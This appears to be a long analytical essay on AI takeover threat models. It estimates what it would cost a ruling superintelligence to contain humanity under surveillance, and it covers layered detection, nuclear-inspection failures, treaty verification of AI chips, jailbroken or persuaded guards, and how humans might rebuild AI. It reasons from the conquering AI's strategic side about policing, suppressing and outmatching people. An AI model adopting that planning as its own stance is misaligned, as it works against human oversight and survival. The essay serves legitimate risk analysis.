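| 1 megawatt | 1,000 H100s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 H100s | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the bottom row, the guards use nearly five times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the AI would have to run most of them away from Earth or their heat would kill the people they were guarding. Watching people therefore takes almost no resources only if hardware is much better than today's or the guards don't each need a data centre. Both seem likely for an AI that has already taken over the world and has centuries to improve its equipment.

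Keeping people alive takes more energy than watching them. If crops turn about 1% of sunlight into food, feeding eight billion people takes about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, ten times the guards' share. Leaving them on Earth with natural sunlight takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, by Yudkowsky's figure, or about 20,000 times the guards' share. If an AI had already decided to leave Earth its sunlight, the guards would add very little to the energy it gave up.

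Watching people indefinitely is possible only if their number eventually stops growing. If the population grew by 1% a year and each new person got ten guards, the guards would need the Sun's entire power output after about 3,200 years. The ruling AI would therefore have to limit births, and the guards would have to enforce that limit too.

The remaining costs are small. The AI would presumably make any computers and robots it let people have, so building controls into them would add little to their price. The guards need checking, and so do their checkers, but having one checker for every ten guards, one more for every ten checkers, and so on without end would add only 11% to the cost of the guards.

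### Surveillance on a human budget

Human governments can't give everyone ten superintelligent guards, but they may soon be able to afford a cruder form of surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what a society would need to survive if someone discovered an easy way for one person to destroy a city. He concludes that in the worst cases it would need police who could stop almost anyone from doing almost anything, with extremely high reliability.

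Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a human officer, who can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or the police. Other people and AI software monitor the officers to prevent abuse. Encryption would not prevent surveillance, since the cameras would record what people typed and what was on their screens.

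Bostrom estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, the world could watch everybody for less than 1% of its income. He bases the $140 on an assumption about how far prices might fall, rather than on the cost of the parts. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, a frightened civilisation could afford universal surveillance without superintelligence. As a share of income, the scheme costs roughly 500 billion times as much as the ten-guard budget.

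The scheme also saves resources by using lightweight software for nearly all the watching and reserving more intensive review for alarms. A ruling AI could do the same, with simple sensors around each person and a smaller number of superintelligent guards on call.

The work of investigating alarms depends on how sensitive the sensors are. If they wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, there would be eight million false alarms a day. No human police force could investigate that many, but 80 billion guards would each have to investigate only about one every 27 years. Human governments also have to limit false alarms because people resent them. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. An AI indifferent to people could lock up a million for every plotter. An AI that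 cared about people slightly would have some reason to hold back, and it may also be the kind most likely to keep them alive.

Bostrom briefly discusses the security motive for killing in a footnote about human rulers. A ruler with robot workers and an AI police force would no longer need the population, and could commit genocide without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. But Bostrom points out that the same police force would weaken the motive, because the ruler could stay in power without killing anyone. This is close to the case for sparing contained humanity. It is harder to apply to a ruling AI, because a human ruler needs the police to work for only a few decades and can survive an occasional failure. An AI with a horizon of billions of years might want much better police.

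### Why layers of detection help, and when they stop helping

In reply to Soares's post, Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could contain humanity using "much less than 1 in a trillion" of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. The energy budget supports the first figure but has no bearing on the second, because guards that use few resources can still miss threats.

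Suppose people make n attempts a year to build a rival AI, and each attempt has a chance m of getting past all the guards. When m is small, the hazard rate is roughly

h ≈ n × m

To keep the total risk below one in a billion over the Sun's lifetime, the yearly risk h must stay below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. With a thousand attempts a year, the chance m of missing any one attempt must be below 2 × 10⁻²². No single sensor is that reliable, but twenty-two independent layers of detection would be enough if each missed one attempt in ten.

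Another of Bostrom's footnotes shows how powerful independent checks can be. Software could send suspicious video, with identities hidden, to a hundred random citizens, and alert the authorities if at least ten thought it worth investigating. If each citizen has only an even chance of recognising a real plot, and they judge independently, the chance that fewer than ten recognise it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. But if the plot looks like an innocent hobby that nobody has learnt to suspect, every citizen will let it pass, however many are asked.

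The formula for m needs an extra term to cover this. Let s be the share of attempts that exploit a flaw common to every layer, μ the chance that a single layer misses an ordinary attempt, and N the number of layers. Then

m = s + (1 − s) × μ^N

If s is one in a million, m can't fall below one in a million, however large N gets. At a thousand attempts a year, one succeeds about every thousand years. Using 480 guards per person instead of ten would still take only about a trillionth of the Sun's energy, but it wouldn't reduce the rate of successful attempts if the new guards had the same flaw.

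A shared flaw is also worse than the formula suggests, because s may not stay constant. People who find a blind spot can use it again and tell others about it. But the guards can repair a flaw once they discover it, and failed attempts would show them where to look.

Small chances of detection also add up against the plotters, because each day spent building an AI is another chance to get caught. If the guards had only a 5% chance of noticing a plot on any given day, a plot that took a year would stay hidden with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Accomplices add to the risk. If each of fifty people has a 5% chance of informing on the others, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only about 8%. Pace's Ramanujan figure avoids both problems only while the work stays inside one head. But these calculations, like the one about layers, assume that the chances are independent. Guards that mistake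 a plot for a hobby on its first day will probably make the same mistake on its hundredth.

The number of attempts, n, matters less than the number of independent layers, because n enters the formula only once, while each new layer multiplies the miss rate by another fraction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Contained humans might try in greater numbers, because freeing their species would be a more sympathetic cause. But even if n rose from a thousand attempts a year to a billion, six more independent layers would offset the increase.

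### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear safeguards are the closest thing we have to a long record of watching the whole world for a forbidden technology. Under them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA says its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, an average of between two and three per site. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency could draw conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards.

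The inspectors have missed some large programmes. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme seriously damaged confidence in the system, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The IAEA and its member states then strengthened the system, especially its ability to find undeclared activities. Iran also had an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and the IAEA still can't determine whether material from it remains outside safeguards.

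Iraq's nuclear programme exposed a flaw shared by several layers of detection. Before 1991, inspections concentrated on the material and sites that governments had declared, so a government could cheat by doing the forbidden work elsewhere. Doubling the number of inspections at declared sites would have added layers of detection, but none of them would have covered undeclared sites.

The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes refusing or limiting inspectors' access without good reason as by far the most important sign that a state might be hiding something. North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria all did this, and all turned out to have broken their agreements. Inspectors can do little about a refusal, however. Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Nuclear Cop* points out that the agency has no authority to compel anyone. Fifteen years after it asked its members to accept stricter inspections,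 a third of them still had not done so.

Iran has since provided a more extreme example. The agency aims to detect within a month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. On 30 July 2025, after the war in June, it wrote to Iran that a check of its stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). Ten months later the check still had not happened. In *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, the Associated Press reporter Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admitted that it could not give the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

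Counting Iraq and the four states on Carnegie's list, at least five countries broke the rules in roughly half a century, or one per decade. The ruling AI would need a system about 10¹⁸ times better to meet the one-in-a-billion limit for the Sun's lifetime. But the comparison is unfair in an important way, because the inspectors came only a few times a year, with a government's permission, to sites the government had mostly chosen. A ruling AI would need nobody's permission and could be everywhere at once, so it would avoid the failures caused by restricted access. The problem with Iraq is harder to dismiss, because an AI that can look anywhere still has to know what to look for.

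### Verifying limits on AI

People have recently started to design inspections for AI itself, and one of the most detailed proposals comes from Soares's institute, MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They mention the security motive in passing, when they list an intentional act "to prevent humans from making powerful competing AIs" among the ways AI might cause human extinction.

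The treaty bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and intelligence agencies would search for old ones. The treaty also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. This is easier to enforce because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research.

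Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Their view is compatible with Soares's remark that killing people "sounds much easier" than monitoring them, although the two seem to conflict. If governments that disagree with each other can hold back superintelligence for decades by counting chips and interviewing researchers, a superintelligence with guards in every room should find it much easier. But Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty might fail because of countries outside it or secret projects inside it, and they need it to last only until researchers learn to build superintelligence safely.

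Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must stop people from misusing known chips, prevent new chips from going untracked, and find chips that are already hidden. As AI comes to need less computation, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, because a small facility is harder to tell from an ordinary building than a large one. The other two tasks remain manageable for longer, since inspectors can monitor each chip individually and only a handful of companies can make advanced chips.

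An AI ruling a contained humanity, however, would control every chip factory from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once nobody can divert new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only at the beginning. Old chips also wear out, so the worst period for the AI would be the first few decades, when people might still have working hardware from before the takeover. After that, they would have to make their own chips, and a secret factory is much larger and easier to find than a secret computer.

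This advantage might not last, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and they warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The trend depends on a large and open research community, which contained humanity wouldn't have (*Could contained humans keep or rediscover the knowledge to build AI?* considers how far people could get without one). But the human brain fits inside a skull and runs on 20 watts, so no law of physics requires a dangerous computer to be large enough to notice.

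The most thorough attempt at layered detection is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own:

- security features built into the AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
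- programmes that reward and protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

If each layer missed one violation in ten and the layers were independent, only one violation in a million would get past all six. The descriptions of the layers suggest this is too optimistic. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie, so a small group of devoted liars might defeat both. All three technical layers also require inspectors to trust equipment that somebody has to design and manufacture. Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers usually can't fix security flaws in a chip's hardware after making it, and that people will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

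Several of these difficulties would disappear for a ruling AI. Baker and colleagues work hard to let rival states check each other without exposing their secrets, but an AI that had conquered everyone would have no reason to protect anyone's secrets. It would make its own chips, so it wouldn't have to trust a foreign supplier, and it could replace every flawed chip in the world without asking who would pay. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find ambiguous evidence should ask for clarification, investigate further, and only later demand that a data centre shut down, whereas the ruling AI could start by shutting it down. It could also use slow, simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as usable within a year, and an AI that controlled everyone's food and medicine could reward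 informers generously.

A ruling AI's designs could still have a flaw it hasn't noticed, and people might compute in some way it hasn't thought of. Greater intelligence makes both less likely, but the AI can't test for a mistake it can't imagine, and considering more methods of computing doesn't prove that it has considered them all. Nobody knows whether the number of possible methods is limited. If it is, a superintelligence might eventually work through all of them and be justified in thinking it was finished.

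### Could the guards change?

Even a surveillance system that began without faults would have to stay that way indefinitely. The guards would be programs running on hardware that decays, and programs that learn can learn the wrong things. Over billions of years, people might also persuade some of the guards to side with them.

Simple decay is the easiest of these to prevent. Suppose the ruling AI keeps seven copies of the guards' program, each with a one-in-a-million chance of damage on any given day, and every night it replaces any copy that differs from the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least four copies are damaged on the same day, which has a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ per year. Such a failure would be very unlikely within the Sun's lifetime, and with seventeen copies it would be very unlikely even within Pace's 10³⁶ years. This assumes that the damage is independent, which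 is more likely if the AI keeps the copies far apart and on different kinds of hardware.

Error correction keeps the guards the same, but it can't detect flaws they had from the start. It also stops them from learning, so people can study a fixed target for as long as they like, while the guards in effect forget every failed attempt. Guards that learn can keep up with new tricks, but they might also learn to ignore alarms. If sensors raised eight million false alarms a day and a real plot came along once in a million years, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ false alarms for every real one, and a guard that learnt from experience alone would learn to ignore them all. The AI could avoid this by staging fake plots to test the guards, and by updating the guards rarely, with long trials before each new version. Most of the remaining danger would then come at the updates, as in the previous section's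 example of escapes that happen when one generation of guards replaces another.

Persuasion seems less likely, since the guards would be much cleverer than the people trying to persuade them. But intelligence has not protected AI systems very well so far. Scher and colleagues point out that the leading models of 2025 remained vulnerable to "jailbreaks", inputs that lead a model to produce things its developers tried to prevent, and the people who wrote those inputs often knew less than the model about most subjects. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it shows that a system can be good at almost everything and still have a weakness that an amateur can find by trial and error, and contained humans would have a lot of time to look for one.

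The ruling AI could wipe the guards' memories every night, so that no prisoner could win a guard over gradually. It could also use guards too simple to hold a conversation, or require several guards to agree before any of them could switch off a sensor. Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard for human surveillance, in which the system operates only with permission from several independent parties. If all the guards were identical, though, an argument that worked on one would work on all. The AI could vary the guards' designs, but then it would have more designs to check, each with its own faults.

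A ruling AI would hardly reduce its total risk of rebellion by killing everyone and dismissing their guards, because it would have to trust an enormous number of other systems anyway. A disloyal guard might be more dangerous than anything people could build, since it would already be a superintelligence with access to good hardware. Ten guards per person means 80 billion of them, so the AI might worry that its guards were a bigger threat than its prisoners. But if it used the Sun's whole output to run systems of 100 watts each, it would have nearly 4 × 10²⁴ of them, and only one in fifty trillion would be a guard. The guards might be less reliable than other systems because they spend their time with hostile people, but they would have to be about fifty trillion times less reliable to double the total risk.

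The commenter who estimated what the AI police would take made the same point, saying that the police would only duplicate security that the AI's society needed everywhere else. This is a good answer to the worry that guards would decay or turn disloyal, since an AI that couldn't prevent that would have worse problems than humanity. It is a weaker answer to the worry about unfamiliar methods, because an AI can check its own components against a record of what they are supposed to be, but it has no such record for people, who will keep thinking of new things to do.

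## Could contained humans keep or rediscover the knowledge to build AI?

The guards have plots to stop only if people can still try to build a rival AI. To do that, people would have to believe it was possible, know the theory, and have the practical skill to turn the theory into a working system. They would also need computers, electricity and training data. A surviving copy of an AI model from before the takeover could replace several of these.

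In the scenario of *But why would the AI kill us?*, people could plausibly build a second superintelligence, because the researchers who built the first would still be alive and the chips would still work. The security argument holds only if this remains possible for people born a million years later, who may never have seen a computer they were free to program.

### Skills that nobody can write down

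In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he and Graham Spinardi dispute the common claim that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. They distinguish *explicit knowledge*, which people can write down and copy, from *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Most of us can ride a bicycle, for example, but couldn't write instructions that would teach a child to do it. Tacit knowledge is lost when the last person who has it dies, even if the explicit knowledge survives in libraries. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a gap of two generations might be enough to lose the tacit knowledge needed for nuclear weapons.

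They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Weapons designers had programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, but still called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it. The designers relied on judgment for what the programs left out. A new designer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried and failed to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook, explaining that it was "too dynamic".

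Few people had this judgment. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. The number fell further after the country stopped testing. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes Linton Brooks, then head of the agency in charge of the weapons, as saying that the designers still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding "could all be carried in one bus".

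Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to say that only testing kept the skill alive. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that the skill mattered. The early history of Los Alamos also suggests that it did. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to direct the laboratory there, thought that the theoretical problems of the bomb needed "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". Less than three years after it was first planned, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because engineering problems that had looked trivial turned out to be hard.

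Later programmes had the American example to follow, and some had much more than that.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Help at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to learn from |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed diagram and description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
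| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and a reactor, but no detailed bomb design |

Having plans for a nuclear bomb didn't make building one quick. Soviet scientists had to repeat the American calculations and experiments, and the British knew what a finished bomb looked like but not how to make many of its parts. American officials have said that Pakistan received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

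The table also shows that losing tacit knowledge isn't much of an obstacle in the long run. All five countries built a bomb, including the three with no design to copy. Iraq worked on one from the mid-1970s until the Gulf War of 1991 but failed, partly because it lacked skilled people and partly because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Even so, people who had the theory, the materials and the freedom to work could probably recreate the lost skills within a decade or two, which is a negligible delay for an AI that plans for billions of years.

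The loss of skill would help the ruling AI mainly by making each attempt to rebuild AI bigger and slower, and so easier to detect. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction. A country that had to reinvent the bomb would need so much time and effort that other countries might detect the work before it succeeded. Among contained humans, a few veterans of AI research might need only months to do something dangerous, but their great-grandchildren would first have to spend years training a community of researchers while guards watched.

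This assumes there is no easy way to build a dangerous AI. The bomb programmes may have been more elaborate than necessary, since most of the countries wanted a sophisticated arsenal. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. AI companies have likewise had good reason to spend heavily on large models and little reason to look for the cheapest way to build a dangerous one, so nobody knows how little that would cost.

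### The Tasmanian case

Archaeologists have an example of what thousands of years of isolation may do to skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians had once had some of the missing technologies and lost them. Their bone tools became gradually rarer and then disappeared about 3,500 years ago. They also seem to have given up fishing about 3,800 years ago and never resumed it, in waters that amazed the Europeans with their abundance. (Henrich mentions a rival interpretation, that the Tasmanians had never fished and the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.)

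Henrich's explanation is that there were too few people to learn from. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Learners also vary, by an amount β, so a few of them may do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes by

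change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill therefore improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, the skill needs about 1,700 learners. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had between 800 and 1,000, so a skill that difficult would have decayed there, while an easier one could have kept improving. This seems to fit the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while bone tools vanished.

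*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and this reading of the record. The model works only if everyone copies the best performer, but studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. If people copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, the link between population size and skill disappears. Vaesen and colleagues also say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes they kept making. Of eight studies that tested population size against other possible causes of cultural complexity, six found that it had no effect.

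Henrich and others object in their reply, *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, that some of this evidence comes from groups in close contact with their neighbours, so the groups' census figures don't show how many people they could learn from. Experiments haven't settled the question either. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) think it plausible that larger populations do better when people copy prestigious individuals, but say more evidence is needed.

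Even if Henrich is right, eight billion contained humans would not be in danger of losing skills they all practised. But N is only the number of people learning a particular skill. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for research towards superintelligence. In Henrich's model, 10,000 learners can sustain a skill with α up to 9.8 times β, but 100 learners can sustain one only up to 5.2 times β. A ruling AI that forbade the research would reduce N to a few secret students, or to none. If there were none, the skill would die out whichever side is right about Tasmania.

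The bigger difference from Tasmania is writing. Contained humans who still had libraries could look up how a neural network learns, whereas the Tasmanians had no written record of how their ancestors had made a bone point. The ruling AI could take the books away (*Could the danger be removed without killing everyone?* covers such measures). If it left them, people would lose only the skills, and would keep the theory for as long as they kept recopying it.

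### How knowledge comes back

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on the laws of heredity went almost unnoticed, and other botanists rediscovered the laws in 1900. Several people invented backpropagation, the main method for training neural networks, between the 1960s and the 1980s, some without knowing of the others' work.

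These people worked at about the same time, from the same books and on the same problems, so their discoveries were not independent in the way that rediscovery after a complete loss would be. Some complex devices have taken much longer to return. The ancient Greeks built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze machine with dozens of gears for predicting the positions of the Sun and Moon, and as far as anyone knows, nobody made anything as intricate for more than a thousand years.

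Suppose people forgot as much as possible, including how to write. Our species is about 300,000 years old. It took nearly all of that time to invent writing, and then about 5,000 years to get from writing to AI. A second attempt might take longer, because miners have used up the ores and fuels that were easiest to reach. It might also be quicker, because farming arose separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the last ice age, which suggests that at least the early steps were not lucky accidents. If each attempt took 300,000 years, there would be time for nearly 17,000 before the Sun died. People would also evolve over such periods, and nobody can say whether their descendants would be better or worse at mathematics. So forgetting could keep a free humanity from building AI for a very long time by human standards, but not for billions of years.

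Contained humans would have an advantage over their ancestors, because they would know that AI was possible. MacKenzie shows how much this kind of knowledge mattered for the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had only a modest research project until 1945, but made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima showed that it worked. Britain's test in 1952 persuaded many in France that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build one. The Americans also disclosed that two different materials had worked, so the Soviet project could safely concentrate on one of them. MacKenzie quotes a group of weapons designers who thought that "the mere fact of knowing" something was possible could focus people's efforts.

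If the ruling AI has guards follow everyone around, the guards are constant proof that thinking machines exist. People under watch might lose the theory, the skills and the machines, but they could hardly forget that such machines are possible. The AI could disguise its guards as animals or gods, or watch from a distance, but this would make its surveillance less reliable.

People probably couldn't learn anything more from the guards. A Roman engineer with a smartphone would have learned that such a device was possible, but not how to make one, because the important parts are too small to see and the phone doesn't contain the tools for making them. A superintelligence's hardware would probably be at least as hard to understand. But a guard is itself a powerful computer, and people might find a use for it without understanding how it works.

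### A theory worked out in one head

Pace's Ramanujan figure works out the basics of AI without any equipment. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the basic theory is short. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer measures how wrong the network's answers are, uses calculus to nudge each number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. An able mathematician who knew that learning machines were possible could probably work this out, and there might be many such people over thousands of years.

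Someone without a computer could think of a hundred promising AI methods but would have no way to tell which one was good. Researchers have chosen most of the details of modern AI by testing alternatives on computers and keeping whatever did best, much as bomb designers needed tests to correct their programs.

The theory would also be hard to pass on. The real Ramanujan learnt much of his mathematics from a printed book, and became known by writing to G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge. He left notebooks full of results without proofs, which took other mathematicians most of the twentieth century to work through. If contained humans had to hand down a theory by word of mouth, each generation would probably understand it slightly less well than the last, as in Henrich's model. They also couldn't find the mistakes by running a program.

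Contained humans would eventually need a machine as well as the theory. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, a group of women with mechanical calculators simulated an implosion in a few weeks, each doing one kind of arithmetic and passing the result on. Training an AI takes far more arithmetic than that. The table uses 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban a training run. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than a hundred times as many. The last column assumes that the number of operations needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year for ten years, based on the annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

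| Who does the arithmetic | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time after ten more years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100 chips | 5 years | 45 minutes |
| A million home computers from the mid-1990s | 300 years | 2 days |
| Eight billion people, one operation per second each | 4 million years | 70 years |

These figures understate the time for the slower rows, because they leave out the time people or machines would spend passing results to each other. With the methods of 2025, people without chips could not build AI just by taking longer. All of humanity, calculating day and night, would need longer than our species has existed, and the guards would presumably notice the attempt.

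The last column is less reassuring for a ruling AI, because if methods kept improving for another decade as they have recently, a roomful of old computers might be enough for an AI of the same ability. Contained humans couldn't continue that progress by themselves, but they would inherit whatever had been published before the takeover. Each additional year of open research before then would therefore reduce the hardware they needed.

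Nobody knows how far the computation needed to build AI could fall. One point of comparison is the human brain, which is commonly estimated to do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, although the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. At that rate, a person uses about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years of learning. An AI might be able to learn a human's abilities with far fewer, but nobody has shown this. If the brain is near the limit of efficiency, contained humans will always need substantial hardware to build AI, but otherwise they might one day need very little.

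The brain is also the one computer the ruling AI can't confiscate without killing or altering its owner. With Pace's "super-babies", people could improve it without building machines. But they would need many generations of selective breeding or advanced genetic technology, and an AI that already had to limit births would be well placed to notice either.

### Chips and surviving copies

Most chips from before the takeover would be gone within a few decades, and replacing them would be hard. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on today's most advanced chips. Turning the technology into a product took about two decades, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs extremely pure chemicals and a large, steady supply of electricity.

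A rival AI might not need the most advanced chips. People made the first microprocessor in 1971 with much simpler equipment, and a free society that had kept its books could probably get back to that stage within a few generations. But simple chips do far less computation per watt and per gram of silicon, so the project would need many more of them. The million home computers in the table would draw roughly as much electricity as a small town. Building a rival AI would therefore take either a large industry to make many simple chips or an even more elaborate one to make a few advanced chips.

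A few clever people can recover lost skills and theory, but they can't rebuild an industry. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the whole system is dismantled. The AI industry depends on an even wider system, including mines, power stations, universities and software companies. Contained humans would have to rebuild much of it before they could make a dangerous number of chips.

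Contained humans might get round all this by using a surviving copy of a trained model. AI companies have published the *weights* of many capable models for anyone to download. Weights are the adjustable numbers that hold everything a model has learnt. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a model with 671 billion of them. The file takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a drive small enough to hold in one hand. People all over the world have downloaded models like this, so the ruling AI could never be sure it had found every copy.

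Someone with a copy of a trained model doesn't need to repeat the training, which takes 10²⁴ operations or more. They can also use the model to learn the theory and to help write the programs for its successor. MacKenzie observes that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people build skills into machines, and a model trained on the work of millions of programmers moves it a long way. After earlier technological losses, people had to recover a dead craftsman's skill by trial and error, but they could learn some of it directly from a working copy of a good model. For the first few decades, a hidden copy might therefore cancel much of the protection that the deaths of the last human experts would otherwise give the AI.

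But a copy is useless without a computer to run it on. Hard drives and memory chips also usually lose their contents within years or decades, so somebody has to keep copying the file to new ones. Paper lasts longer, but at 2,000 weights per page the DeepSeek model would fill about 670,000 books of 500 pages each. A large model therefore almost certainly couldn't survive a thousand years without electronics, though the theory of neural networks could, because it fits into a single textbook. Any model the public had before the takeover would also be weaker than the ruling AI, which limits the harm the public model could do (*How much damage could a rival built in containment do?*).

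Hardware is therefore the bottleneck. Every route to a rival AI needs it, and people can't recover it by thinking or hide it in a book. Once the last old machines had failed, a population without a chip industry couldn't build a dangerous AI, even if it preserved the complete theory and had brilliant mathematicians for thousands of years. The yearly risk would be highest in the first decades and then fall steeply, as in the earlier example, where most of the total risk comes in the first century.

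The risk of contained humans building AI wouldn't fall to zero, and a lack of industry would hold them back only as long as the ruling AI kept them from rebuilding it. Left alone, they would probably rebuild it within a few centuries if they still had books, or within a few hundred thousand years if they had nothing. If the AI kept preventing this, the risk would depend on whether its guards could ever overlook a chip factory, which seems extremely unlikely, or whether people could find a way to compute without one, which is much harder to rule out.

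The ruling AI would also have to be willing to keep people without computers. The commenter who proposed drones for every person imagined a comfortable world. People there would keep the theory, much of the skill and plenty of hardware, so only the drones and the controls in their computers would stop them from building a rival AI. People restricted to the technology of 1900 would be far less dangerous but much poorer and sicker, and an AI that spared them because it cared about them slightly might not want that.

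## How much damage could a rival built in containment do?

If contained humans found a way to compute that the guards had overlooked and ran a rival AI on it, the ruling AI would lose some share of its expected value. That share is the rival's *severity*. The expected loss is the chance of a rival times its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a rival that takes a millionth of the ruling AI's expected value is no worse than a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of a rival that takes all of it.

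A ruling AI can lose everything only once, but it can face repeated rivals that each do little damage. Its expected loss then depends on the expected number of rivals, which is the yearly hazard times the number of years. At a hazard of one in a billion per year, it should expect about five rivals before the Sun dies. At least one is almost certain to appear, but if each takes a millionth of what the AI has, the total expected loss is about five millionths.

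### The size of the mismatch

Pace, in the 2022 exchange, imagined a rival with a trillionth of the ruling AI's computing power. That is too much for a hidden rival if the ruling AI uses the Sun's whole output. A trillionth of that output is about 380 terawatts, twenty times what human civilisation uses today, and nobody could hide that on Earth. A secret rival might run on 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 GPUs use. Even if its hardware were as efficient as the ruling AI's, it would have about one part in 4 × 10¹⁹ of the ruling AI's computing power.

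The rival could try to grow, but it would have to double in size 65 times to catch up with the AI. After the first 20 doublings, it would be using about half as much power as humanity does now, which the guards would almost certainly notice.

The ruling AI would also have a head start of centuries or more in designing weapons and defences. This advantage might shrink if technology has a limit, because a clever newcomer could eventually learn everything worth knowing. But the newcomer would still have no factories, and the ruling AI would control every mine, power station and launch site on Earth. As a last resort, the ruling AI could destroy the planet with about a week of the Sun's energy output, though it would need far less energy to disable a few computers.

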